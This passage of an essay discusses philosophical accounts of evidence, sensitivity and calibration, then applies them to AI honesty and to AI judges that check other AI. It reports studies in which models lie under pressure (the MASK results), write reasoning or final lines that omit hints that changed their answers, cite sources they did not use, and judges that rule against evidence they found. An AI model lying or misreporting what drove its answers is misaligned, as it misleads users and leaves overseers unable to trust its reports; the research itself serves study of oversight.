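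Judith Jarvis Thomson noticed the parallel between lotteries and legal cases in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). She looked for a causal link between the evidence and the fact. The colour of a bus helps cause a witness to report that colour, but the accident doesn't cause the company's market share. Enoch and his co-authors reject the causal theory of knowledge behind this proposal. They are more sympathetic to Martin Smith's idea that good evidence makes error surprising. If the witness is wrong, people look for an explanation, perhaps poor light, but they need none if the market share points to the wrong company, because they expected that to happen 30% of the time.

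None of this makes the first ticket owner irrational. The odds are the only evidence this owner has, so a credence of one in a million is correct, and only the claim to know is in doubt. Enoch and colleagues mention Mark Schroeder's suggestion that statistics can support credences but not outright beliefs. Model A is in a worse position than the ticket owner because it has the test result and ignores it, which violates the requirement of total evidence whatever the correct account of knowledge is.

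### Objections to sensitivity

One objection is that Nozick's condition violates closure, the principle that people know whatever they correctly deduce from things they know. A woman looking at her hands believes that she has hands, and she would not believe it if she had lost them in an accident. She also believes that she is not a bodiless brain being fed illusions by a computer, but she would believe this even if she were one. By Nozick's condition, she can know that she has hands but not that she is not a bodiless brain, even though having hands implies that she is not one.

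Nozick accepted this result and gave up closure. He thought the failure of closure explained why sceptical arguments are hard to refute even though people know many ordinary things. An example from Saul Kripke makes that position harder to accept. A driver passes a real red barn in a district full of fake barns, none of which can be red. If the object were not a red barn, the driver would not believe it was one. But if it were not a barn, it might be a fake of another colour, and the driver would still believe it was a barn. On Nozick's account, the driver can then know that there is a red barn by the road without knowing that there is a barn.

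In reply, Keith DeRose keeps closure by giving sensitivity a smaller role. He argues that people tend not to call an insensitive belief knowledge because raising the question makes them apply a higher standard. By that standard, the woman does not know that she has hands either, while by everyday standards she knows both things.

Sensitivity also seems to rule out much knowledge gained by induction. In an example from Ernest Sosa, someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall building and believes that it will soon reach the basement, as bags always have. If the bag had snagged on the way, the person would still believe that it would reach the basement. A defender can reply that when a prediction is false, there are often earlier signs that it will fail. If the sun were not going to rise tomorrow, astronomers would probably have noticed something by now. But this reply does not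 cover Sosa's case, because a snagged bag gives no warning.

Sosa preferred a condition called safety, which requires that a belief formed in this way could not easily have been false. The belief about the rubbish is safe if bags rarely snag. However, the belief that a lottery ticket has lost is false only once in a million times, so showing that it is unsafe takes further argument. Michael Pardo has argued that safety is what matters in law. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defend their account against him and question whether safety has much legal value.

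The 2012 paper avoids much of this dispute because it assumes only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal, and not that knowledge requires sensitivity. The examples of the barn and the rubbish chute do not refute this weaker claim, but it leaves open how much accuracy anyone should give up for sensitivity.

### Why a court might still want sensitive evidence

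Enoch and colleagues think the law should not give up any accuracy for the sake of knowledge. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children. One convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge, while the other uses any evidence and convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge.

Their own case for sensitive evidence rests on incentives, an idea they adapt from Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence about a defendant's character. Suppose John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket, and the fine for gatecrashing is $100. If the court convicts on crowd statistics, he will pay the fine whatever he does, so he might as well sneak in. Now suppose the court relies on a camera that identifies 90% of gatecrashers and wrongly identifies 5% of people who paid. Sneaking in raises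 his expected fine from $5 to $90. The deterrent effect is

fine × (chance of conviction if guilty − chance of conviction if innocent)

and it is zero when the verdict does not depend on what John did.

This gives insensitive beliefs a practical drawback that the calculations about patients leave out. John's behaviour depends on how the court will decide, whereas how a doctor reads a test has no effect on whether the patient is ill. The argument applies only where the way decisions are made affects people's behaviour. Enoch and colleagues accept that where incentives are weak, or other benefits outweigh them, a court may have no practical reason to distrust statistics.

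### Treating oneself as a thermometer

Calibration matters more directly in debates about how people should respond to evidence about their own reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of a witness who confidently picks a murderer out of a line-up and then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident. This finding isn't about the particular suspect, but it seems to give the witness a reason to be less sure. Philosophers call it higher-order evidence, to distinguish it from first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question, as the witness's memory of the murderer's face does.

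In *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, Schoenfield (2015) describes a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns that lack of oxygen at the plane's altitude may have impaired the pilot's reasoning. Pilots in this condition get such calculations right only half the time. According to calibrationism, the pilot's credence that there is enough fuel should equal the pilot's expected reliability, which is 50%.

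The pilot must estimate this reliability without relying on the calculation itself. Otherwise an overconfident pilot could argue, "I worked out that there is enough fuel, and there is enough fuel, so this must be one of the times I got it right." Schoenfield compares this to using a thermometer's own reading to prove that the thermometer is accurate.

The comparison comes from White's *On treating oneself and others as thermometers* (2009). People often treat others' beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts, and White asks whether they should treat their own the same way. He considers, without fully endorsing, a rule that someone who reaches a conclusion should give it a credence equal to their expected reliability on that question.

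Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, object that this rule leaves out the original evidence. In their example, an anaesthetist, Anton, has medical data that settle whether a patient needs dose A or dose B, and he correctly concludes that it is B. A cook then tells him that his breakfast contained mushrooms that impair reasoning, and that doctors who eat them choose the right dose only 60% of the time. (The mushrooms were in fact harmless, but Anton has no reason to suspect this.) His colleague Anna has the same data and hears the same warning, but she has misread the data and concluded that the dose is A. Under White's rule, Anton should be 60% confident in B and Anna 60% confident in A, and both are fully rational, even though only Anton read the data correctly.

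Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose that the 60% should go to whichever option the evidence favours. Both doctors should be 60% confident in B, and Anna is irrational if she favours A. Under this rule, people who have no reason to doubt their reasoning should believe what the evidence supports, to the degree that it supports it.

They also reject the view that Anton could remain nearly certain of dose B while being only 60% sure that his evidence supports it. If he did this for ten patients, he would be confident that all ten doses were right. But someone who is right 60% of the time gets ten in a row only 0.6% of the time, so he could conclude that the mushrooms had not affected him, even though no one had checked any of the doses.

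### Schoenfield's dilemma

Schoenfield argues that both rules fail. White's rule, which ties credence to a person's own judgement, makes it too easy to be rational. Suppose someone with an excellent record at simple reasoning about coins sees 100 heads in a row and concludes that tails is due. Under White's rule, high confidence in tails is rational because this person can expect to be reliable. Almost everyone has a good record at some kind of everyday reasoning, so the rule would excuse many mistakes.

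Under a weaker rule, matching one's reliability would be necessary for a credence to be rational, but not sufficient. A person who had misread the evidence might then have no rational credence available. Schoenfield finds this implausible, especially when a trustworthy adviser has just explained what the evidence supports.

The rule that Sliwa and Horowitz propose avoids these problems but has other odd results. Suppose a mother is 80% confident that her child will win a dance competition, and then learns that her confidence in her children is always 20 points too high. She can infer that the evidence supports 60%, so that should be her new credence. Under a rule in the same spirit, however, she would have to go 20 points below what the evidence supports, to 40%, which corrects the same error twice.

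Schoenfield's deeper complaint is that the motivation for calibrationism doesn't support this rule. If a thermometer that is right half the time reads 53 degrees, one should be 50% confident that it is 53 degrees, not 50% confident in whatever the temperature really is. In the same way, 60% measures how often drugged doctors' judgements are right, not how often the dose that the evidence favours is right. In Anton's case, the evidence always favours the right dose, so doctors who all put 60% on that dose would be right every time and therefore badly underconfident. If the drugged doctors put 60% on their own judgements, they would be perfectly calibrated as a group, even though two in five of them had misread the data.

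Schoenfield proposes treating calibrationism as a principle for reasoning, not as a test of whether a belief is rational. Anna has no independent way to tell that she misread the data, so lowering her confidence in her conclusion is a sensible next step. An outside observer can still point out that Anna's evidence does not support dose A. Schoenfield presents this only as a sketch. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ru Ye defends another version of the view, which discounts the original evidence because of doubts about reliability.

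### Seidenfeld on calibration as an aim

Teddy Seidenfeld, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), argued that calibration is a poor aim for a forecaster in both the long run and the short run. His long-run argument builds on Dawid's theorem that a coherent Bayesian, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, expects to be well calibrated. The theorem applies whatever the forecaster's opinions are, provided the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Two coherent forecasters can therefore disagree about the weather every day while each is practically certain of being calibrated in the end. That expectation gives neither of them a reason to prefer one set of opinions to the other. Their eventual calibration records would not settle the matter either, because a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the weather.

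Short records can also mislead when the questions are connected. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 claims that all depend on who wins one election. Either all the claims will be true or none will, so the record will look badly calibrated even if 70% was a reasonable credence.

Seidenfeld's most damaging point is that rewarding calibration over a short run gives forecasters a reason to ignore evidence. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients, of whom 26 test positive and 74 test negative. If n patients each have probability p of being ill, the expected squared difference between p and the share who are actually ill is p(1 − p)/n. If the doctor reports a 69% chance of illness for patients who test positive and 3% for those who test negative, the expected calibration error, weighted by group size, is 0.0024. If the doctor reports 20% for everyone, it falls to 0.0007, because chance variations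 partly cancel across the larger group.

A doctor judged only on calibration would therefore do better by pretending not to have seen the tests. The Brier score removes this incentive, because the doctor can expect to score better by using the tests.

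## Which failure makes an AI less honest?

Misreporting certainty is the more direct failure of honesty, because a model that states 95% when its credence is 69% asserts something it does not believe. A model that ignores its evidence can still report its beliefs accurately, and it makes a false report only when it claims or implies that the evidence shaped its answer. But false reports about what an answer is based on are common and harder for a listener to detect.

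### Honesty and truthfulness

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) calls an AI system honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods. An honest system can therefore be untruthful if its beliefs are false, because honesty requires its reports to match its credences rather than the facts.

"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) proposes holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, partly because applying it doesn't require working out what a system believes. The paper also warns that a rule requiring only honesty could backfire. If a system earns more reward by telling customers that a product is safe, training could make the system believe this, and the claim would then be honest even if it were false. The paper calls this "strategic delusion".

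No system can avoid every falsehood, so the proposed standard forbids negligent ones. A falsehood is negligent if the statement was unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Whether a falsehood is negligent depends on what information the system had, but not on why it made the statement.

This standard covers both faults. If a lease requires three months' notice and the model answers "two months" without using the lease, the answer is negligent because the right figure was in the input. Overstated certainty can also be negligent. Evans and colleagues note that even a statement that is probably true may be unacceptable if it suggests far more confidence than it deserves. But the standard doesn't cover a model that ignores the lease and happens to give the right figure, because its statement is true.

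### Lying and being wrong

According to *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. Its 1,500 examples separate the two. In each, one prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement. Neutral prompts then ask about the same fact three times, plus two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief, but an evasive one doesn't.

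GPT-4o lied in 45% of the examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27% and Grok 2 in 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not describe current ones.

### Three reports in one answer

MASK tests claims about the world. A model can also misreport how sure it is or where its answer came from. Suppose the model tells the tenant, "Your lease requires two months' notice. I'm 99% sure, and I took this from clause 12." The notice period, the stated confidence and the cited source can each be false while the other two are true.

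| Report | True if | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The lease requires two months | It does | Read the lease |
| The model is 99% sure | Its credence is 99% | Compare with a measure of internal confidence |
| The answer comes from clause 12 | A different clause 12 would have led to a different answer | Edit the clause and run the model again |

A miscalibrated model can still report its confidence honestly. If Model C really has a credence of 95%, its report is honest but mistaken.

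Insensitivity isn't a false report either. Model A would be honest if it told patients, "20% is the overall rate, and I haven't used your test result," but it would misstate the basis for its estimate if it wrote, "Given your test result, your risk is 20%." The agents that reported a missing gene were honest about their evidence even when they answered from memory, unlike the models that described images nobody had sent.

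A model can also imply a basis for its answer without stating one. A tenant who uploads a lease and is told "two months" will naturally assume the figure comes from that lease. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about probabilities. A confident statement that something is exactly 72% likely suggests that new evidence would hardly change the figure, so the listener has little reason to look further. Model A's unqualified 20% would likewise discourage a patient from asking about the test.

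### Stated and internal confidence

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) found that almost all the models it tested answered decisively even when their internal confidence was low. When asked to express uncertainty, the models hedged, but their hedges often didn't match their internal confidence.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch in a larger comparison, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probability each model gave to its chosen answer. Within a task, the average correlation was only 0.135. One reason is that models trained to follow instructions often give ratings near the top of the scale and internal probabilities near 100%, which leaves little variation to correlate. These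 models' ratings were also less well calibrated than base models' ratings, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29 compared with 0.19.

The gap is clearest in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Yet simple classifiers using the models' internal activity can partly separate right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), Gemma 3 4B got 16% of a set of ten-option questions right. Its ECE was 0.50 based on token probabilities and 0.78 based on stated confidence.

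Models can also understate what they know. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions made models abstain far more often, although they answered most of those questions correctly without the option. But guessing would get half of them right, so some of the abstentions may have been honest.

These comparisons all depend on how researchers measure internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on the same written reasoning. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on very hard expert questions, average confidence was 61% using token probabilities, 70% using repeated sampling and 82% using a method that also uses the model's internal activity. An AI judge rated the decisiveness of the model's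 wording at 55%, and the model got 11% of the questions right.

By all three measures, the model's wording expressed less confidence than the model had internally. Matching the wording to that confidence would have made the model more honest but also more overconfident. The comparison between confidence and accuracy is only rough, because the confidence figures are averages over reasoning steps, and a sound step can precede a wrong answer.

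### Questions that have no answer

A model may be able to recognise a faulty question internally and still answer it fluently. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of questions. One mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. The other contains real questions from Reddit, half of which rest on a false assumption. The table shows how well different signals separated sound questions from faulty ones, given as the range of AUROC scores across the models.

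| Signal | Unanswerable questions | False assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| The model's reply when asked directly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words in the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Internal activity | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

Most of the unanswerable questions can be identified by their vocabulary, which makes the near-perfect result for internal activity less impressive. The Reddit questions are a fairer test. Internal activity was still a better predictor than wording of whether those questions were answerable, while confidence in the answer had almost no predictive value.

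This affects what users read. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B challenged none of 120 false assumptions. When Wagner told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of sound questions. In one case it wrongly said that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Wagner then gave the instruction only when a classifier reading the model's internal activity flagged a question, and the model challenged 42% of false assumptions and 14% of sound questions. When Wagner gave the instruction equally often but at random, it challenged 26% of false assumptions and 20% of sound questions.

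This does not show that the model knew the assumptions were false and hid it. A classifier can extract information that the model never uses, and Wagner did not alter the internal activity to see whether the model's answers would change. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that altering internal activity in two other small models could control whether they declined to answer, so some internal signals of this kind do affect behaviour.

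### Does written reasoning name what drove the answer?

Written reasoning is faithful if its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning by checking for contradictions. As *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains, a model may answer "Yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", so its reasons can't fully explain both answers.

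A more controlled test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints towards a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer the hint suggested. Its reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 70% of these cases, and the rates for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%.

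| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% |
| A tag in the question gives this answer | 70% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79% |

The rates depend on the wording of the hints and on the scoring method. A different method put the overall rate at 83%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 75%, while Chen and colleagues (2025) found 39% with less explicit hints. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

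A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning but only 29% of the final answers. Young interprets this as suppression. But the prompt only required the models to pick an option, so a short answer that leaves out the hint is incomplete but not false.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, removed this ambiguity by requiring models to end with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". They counted a user's suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it present but in at most one of four runs without it. Nine of eleven leading models named only 1–31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 named 55% of them, but also named 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini named 71% of influential suggestions and 65% of those that had made no difference, so users could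 learn little from its final line about whether a suggestion had mattered.

Some of these false lines may be honest mistakes, since a model may lack information about what changed its answer. But missing information can't fully explain them. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, it learned to do so fairly well, but its final line was still no more accurate than chance. Training the final line directly raised its average accuracy across influential and non-influential suggestions from 49% to 86%. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting the influence of other sources, such as software tools.

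Citations are also reports about evidence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes that a cited document can support a claim even if the model never used it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this by copying four words from a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the edit, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

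On three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, models moved the citation to the edited passage for 9–15% of claims. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better. The test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the original citation was false.

Some of the research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that written reasoning may be more reliable when a model needs it to solve the problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deleted single steps from models' reasoning. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 changed their answers less than 18% of the time, while o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason by reinforcement learning, changed its answers 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks. A model that can answer without its written steps can more easily present reasons that had no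 effect on its answer.

### The case for calibration

A tenant who reads "99% sure" may give notice without calling a lawyer. Outsiders can check that stated certainty against a record of past answers, without editing any leases.

Calibration compares a model's stated confidence with how often its claims are true, not with what the model believes. Evans and colleagues describe a system that assigns 90% confidence to each of ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false. The system is perfectly calibrated, but if it knows which statement is false, all ten reports misstate how confident it is, and it could have chosen the false statement to deceive someone.

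### The case for sensitivity

If the evidence could not have changed a belief, a sincere report of that belief tells the listener nothing about the evidence. The report may still be useful, as the odds are useful to someone with a lottery ticket. But the tenant asked about one lease, and on that question the answer is no better than a guess made without reading the lease.

The problem is worse when the model agrees with the person asking. Suppose a doctor is choosing between two diagnoses and is 60% sure of one of them. The model agrees and also states 60%. If it worked from the patient's data and is right 60% of the time whichever illness the patient has, its agreement should raise the doctor's confidence to 69% (odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). If it repeated the doctor's suggestion, the doctor should stay at 60%. A model that always copies doctors who are right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated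 at 60%, so the doctor can distinguish the two cases only if the model accurately reports what it based its answer on.

Evans and colleagues include a form of insensitivity in their most precise definition of an AI lie. The definition considers many similar situations in which the facts or the speaker's knowledge differ. A false statement is a lie if, across those situations, what the speaker states closely follows its own benefit and hardly follows the facts. A model that answers "two months" out of habit isn't lying by this definition, because its answer follows neither closely. A landlord's chatbot that always states whatever period earns the landlord most is lying when that answer is false, even if training has made the chatbot believe it.

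By the ordinary definition, misstating certainty is dishonest and insensitivity to input is not. But a listener who wrongly believes that an answer is based on the input can be misled more persistently. Recalibration can correct a model that says "99%" when it is right 80% of the time, but a tenant with an unusual lease still won't know whether the model's answer took that lease into account.

### Does a model have beliefs to misreport?

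If models have no beliefs, they can't be dishonest in the ordinary sense. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that carrying information is not enough for belief, because minds that have beliefs also have states that represent the world without being beliefs. This is its reply to the simple argument that models have beliefs because they know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something involves believing it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The classifiers that detect faulty questions provide evidence of accuracy, but they do not show that the model uses what they detect.

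The behavioural reply defines belief by what a model does. For Ren and colleagues, a model believes whatever it answers consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. Evans and colleagues expect a good account of AI beliefs to predict how a system acts when it is working competently, and to match the computations behind its behaviour. On this view, a model that gives one answer to neutral questions and the opposite in a press statement has misreported its belief, whether or not it has a mind. The definition works less well for degrees of certainty, because the available measures of internal confidence can differ by 20 points on the same text.

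The objection mostly doesn't apply to reports about evidence. A tester can establish from the model's behaviour whether a different clause would have changed the answer, without deciding what the model believes. If a model's output attributes the answer to clause 12, but the answer stays the same whatever clause 12 contains, the attribution is false even if the model is incapable of lying.

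## Which failure does more damage when AI helps to check AI?

Insensitivity to evidence usually does more damage when one AI model checks another. If a judge (a model that scores or rules on another model's output) overstates its confidence, an overseer can use past cases to correct the percentages it gives, or ignore them and use only its ranking. Neither remedy works if the judge's verdict doesn't depend on whether the output is faulty. But miscalibration does more damage when a system automatically acts on the judge's confidence.

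People use AI judges because AI models produce far more text and code than anyone can read. A judge may rank outputs so that people can review the most suspicious ones, it may itself rule on each output, or it may supply the scores used to train another model. How much each fault matters depends on the judge's role.

### Reviewing 100 outputs out of 1,000

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty, and people have time to review 100. One judge gives every output a 5% chance of being faulty. It is perfectly calibrated, but reviewers can only choose at random and will find about five faults. Another judge gives 100 outputs a 90% chance of being faulty and the rest 1%. Only 40 of those 100 are faulty, so the judge is badly overconfident, but reviewers who read them will find 40 faults.

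| Use of the judge | Says 5% every time | Flags 100 outputs at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| People review 100 outputs | About 5 faults found | 40 faults found |
| The system rejects flagged outputs automatically | Nothing rejected, 50 faults pass | 40 faults and 60 good outputs rejected, 10 faults pass |

Whether automatic rejection is a mistake depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with losing a good output. At the true 40% chance of a fault, rejecting an output makes sense if a missed fault does more than 1.5 times as much harm. At the stated 90%, rejecting it seems to make sense if a missed fault does more than 0.11 times as much. The overconfidence therefore leads to a wrong decision only when the ratio is between 0.11 and 1.5. If a faulty output could destroy a database, rejecting all 100 outputs is right even though 60 are good.

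A judge that gives every output the same score provides no training signal, because no output earns more reward than another. The judge that flags 100 outputs trains the model to avoid whatever triggers a flag, which reduces faults if the faults themselves are the trigger. But a judge can also rank current outputs well while being insensitive to the faults, if it flags clumsy wording that happens to accompany them. Training may then improve the wording and leave the faults in place.

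### Judges that rule against evidence they have found

Real AI judges respond to some evidence and neglect the rest. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four judges factual claims and evidence collected by human annotators. The judges could rule that a claim was supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence, or lacking enough evidence. On 150 claims the annotators labelled as conflicting, the judges ruled "supported" or "refuted" 21–48% of the time. One of these claims is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but qualifies the refutation for people with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older AI judges ruled "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

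These rates would have been higher if the prompt had not included three examples and a long explanation of when to answer "conflicting". With a neutral prompt, the four judges ruled one way on 59–64% of the claims.

Xu tested whether the judges had missed the counterevidence by asking them, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways and requiring a quotation for each side. Two judges failed a check on whether this question worked for them. Of the other two, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases it had got wrong, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45.

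In another version, the judges had to list the evidence for and against each claim before ruling. GPT-5.6 Terra then ruled one way on 27 of the conflicting claims, down from 44, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 33, down from 45. About two-thirds of these rulings went against evidence the judge had just listed.

Some of these rulings may be defensible, since a judge can list a weak piece of counterevidence and reasonably decide that it doesn't matter. Nobody has independently checked the "conflicting" labels. Xu also did not rerun the judges with the counterevidence removed, so the study doesn't show how much it affected their verdicts.

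*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) did change the input. Its judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. Each judge ruled three times on its own, then three more times with a note in its prompt saying that an expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. Programs that check the finished task supplied the right answers. The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task.

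In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the agent with 99% confidence. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 records and wrote that the evidence "strongly indicates" success, but failed the agent out of deference to the expert.

An expert's opinion is evidence too, so the judge should become somewhat less sure. If the expert is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the judge, the odds that the agent succeeded should fall from 99 to 99 × 0.1/0.9 = 11, which is still a 92% chance. The judge should change its verdict only if the expert is right more than 99% of the time.

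Three models, including Claude Opus 4.7 itself, compared each judge's work with and without the note. They classed 75% of the harmful reversals by Claude Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 as cases like this one, where the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. The two smaller open models more often stopped investigating early or invented a reason to change the verdict.

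A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But when Sonnet's own verdict was wrong, it used the note to correct itself only 12% of the time, down from 30%. On these figures, the instruction is worth adding if the judge is right more than 58% of the time on its own. The instruction might work less well against other misleading material, because Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what the note would contain.

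### An incomplete record

A misleading input can be an outdated citation rather than a false opinion. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested judges on answers that cited internet standards, the technical documents that specify how the internet works. In 48 of these answers, a newer standard had replaced the cited one. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other.

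In some runs, the judges also saw a record entry stating whether the cited standard was still in force. With a correct record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 of the old standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it is incomplete |
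|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

A judge is most useful where the record is wrong, since a lookup can handle the rest. Gemini found almost all of the faults in those cases without the record, but almost none with it. Across all 48 faults, every judge caught fewer with the incomplete record than with no record.

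The judges had no warning that the official record was half empty, and trusting such a record is often sensible. But the overseer may not know about the gaps either, and the judges rarely mentioned any problem with the answers they wrongly passed. When Shah and colleagues added an option to report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, while none of the other judges used it for more than three.

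The warning seems to have made the judges set the record aside instead of weighing it against the documents. Some older standards in the test were still in force because a newer one had updated them without replacing them. With no record, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 such standards. Adding the record, which was correct about all of them, reduced these errors to zero, but adding the warning as well brought the number back to eight.

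### Insensitive judges as a training signal

A model trained on a reward model's scores can learn that reward model's mistakes. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) checked whether reward models change their rankings when the request changes. They collected 1,097 sets of four responses, each in a different style. For every set, they had AI models write four requests, each best answered by a different response. In one set, the responses define armed robbery. A request for a precise legal definition calls for the short, formal response, while a request for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop calls for a long, casual one.

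A reward model that ignored the request would put the same response first all four times and score 25%. The best of 24 reward models scored 49%. When the models only had to choose between two responses, the best score was 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. These models use the request, but often not enough to change which response they rank first. Some of the choices counted as errors may be reasonable, because the best style is partly a matter of taste and people checked only a fifth of the sets.

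Zhou and Li also reworded each request to see whether the ranking stayed the same. A reward model could pass this invariance test by ignoring the requests.

Poor feedback can be worse than none. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a model revise its answers using criticism from a judge that had not seen the instructions those answers had to follow. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, and each further round lowered it more. When the researchers told the model to revise without giving it any criticism, the share rose to 87%. When they gave it an exact list of the failed requirements, the share reached 90%. Criticism from a judge without the relevant material also made answers worse on a question-answering task, but had no clear effect on arithmetic.

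These judges lacked the evidence, whereas the judges in the earlier experiments had it and overrode it. The result is similar for the model receiving the criticism, because in both cases the criticism doesn't depend on the real faults. A more capable judge did not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues had three judges, whose prices differed at least tenfold, assess whether statements agreed with a source text. The judges scored 57–59% without the source, where 50% is chance, and 78–80% with it.

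An insensitive judge can also directly reward the wrong behaviour. If the judges that gave agents credit for ignoring reversed biological data were used in training, they would teach agents to keep ignoring it.

### Does a critic make a judge check the evidence?

Debate, in which models argue about an answer in front of a judge, is one proposal for making judges respond to evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested it on programming and logic puzzles. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed and why. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

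| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

In the first three pairs, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7–10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic had given the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail.

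In the last two pairs, the judge did much less of its own checking when a critic was present. It treated the critic's disagreement as testimony, much as the judges in the previous experiment treated the expert's note. But the critics in these pairs were also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so they could not have helped even a careful judge much. Five pairs are too few to separate these two explanations.

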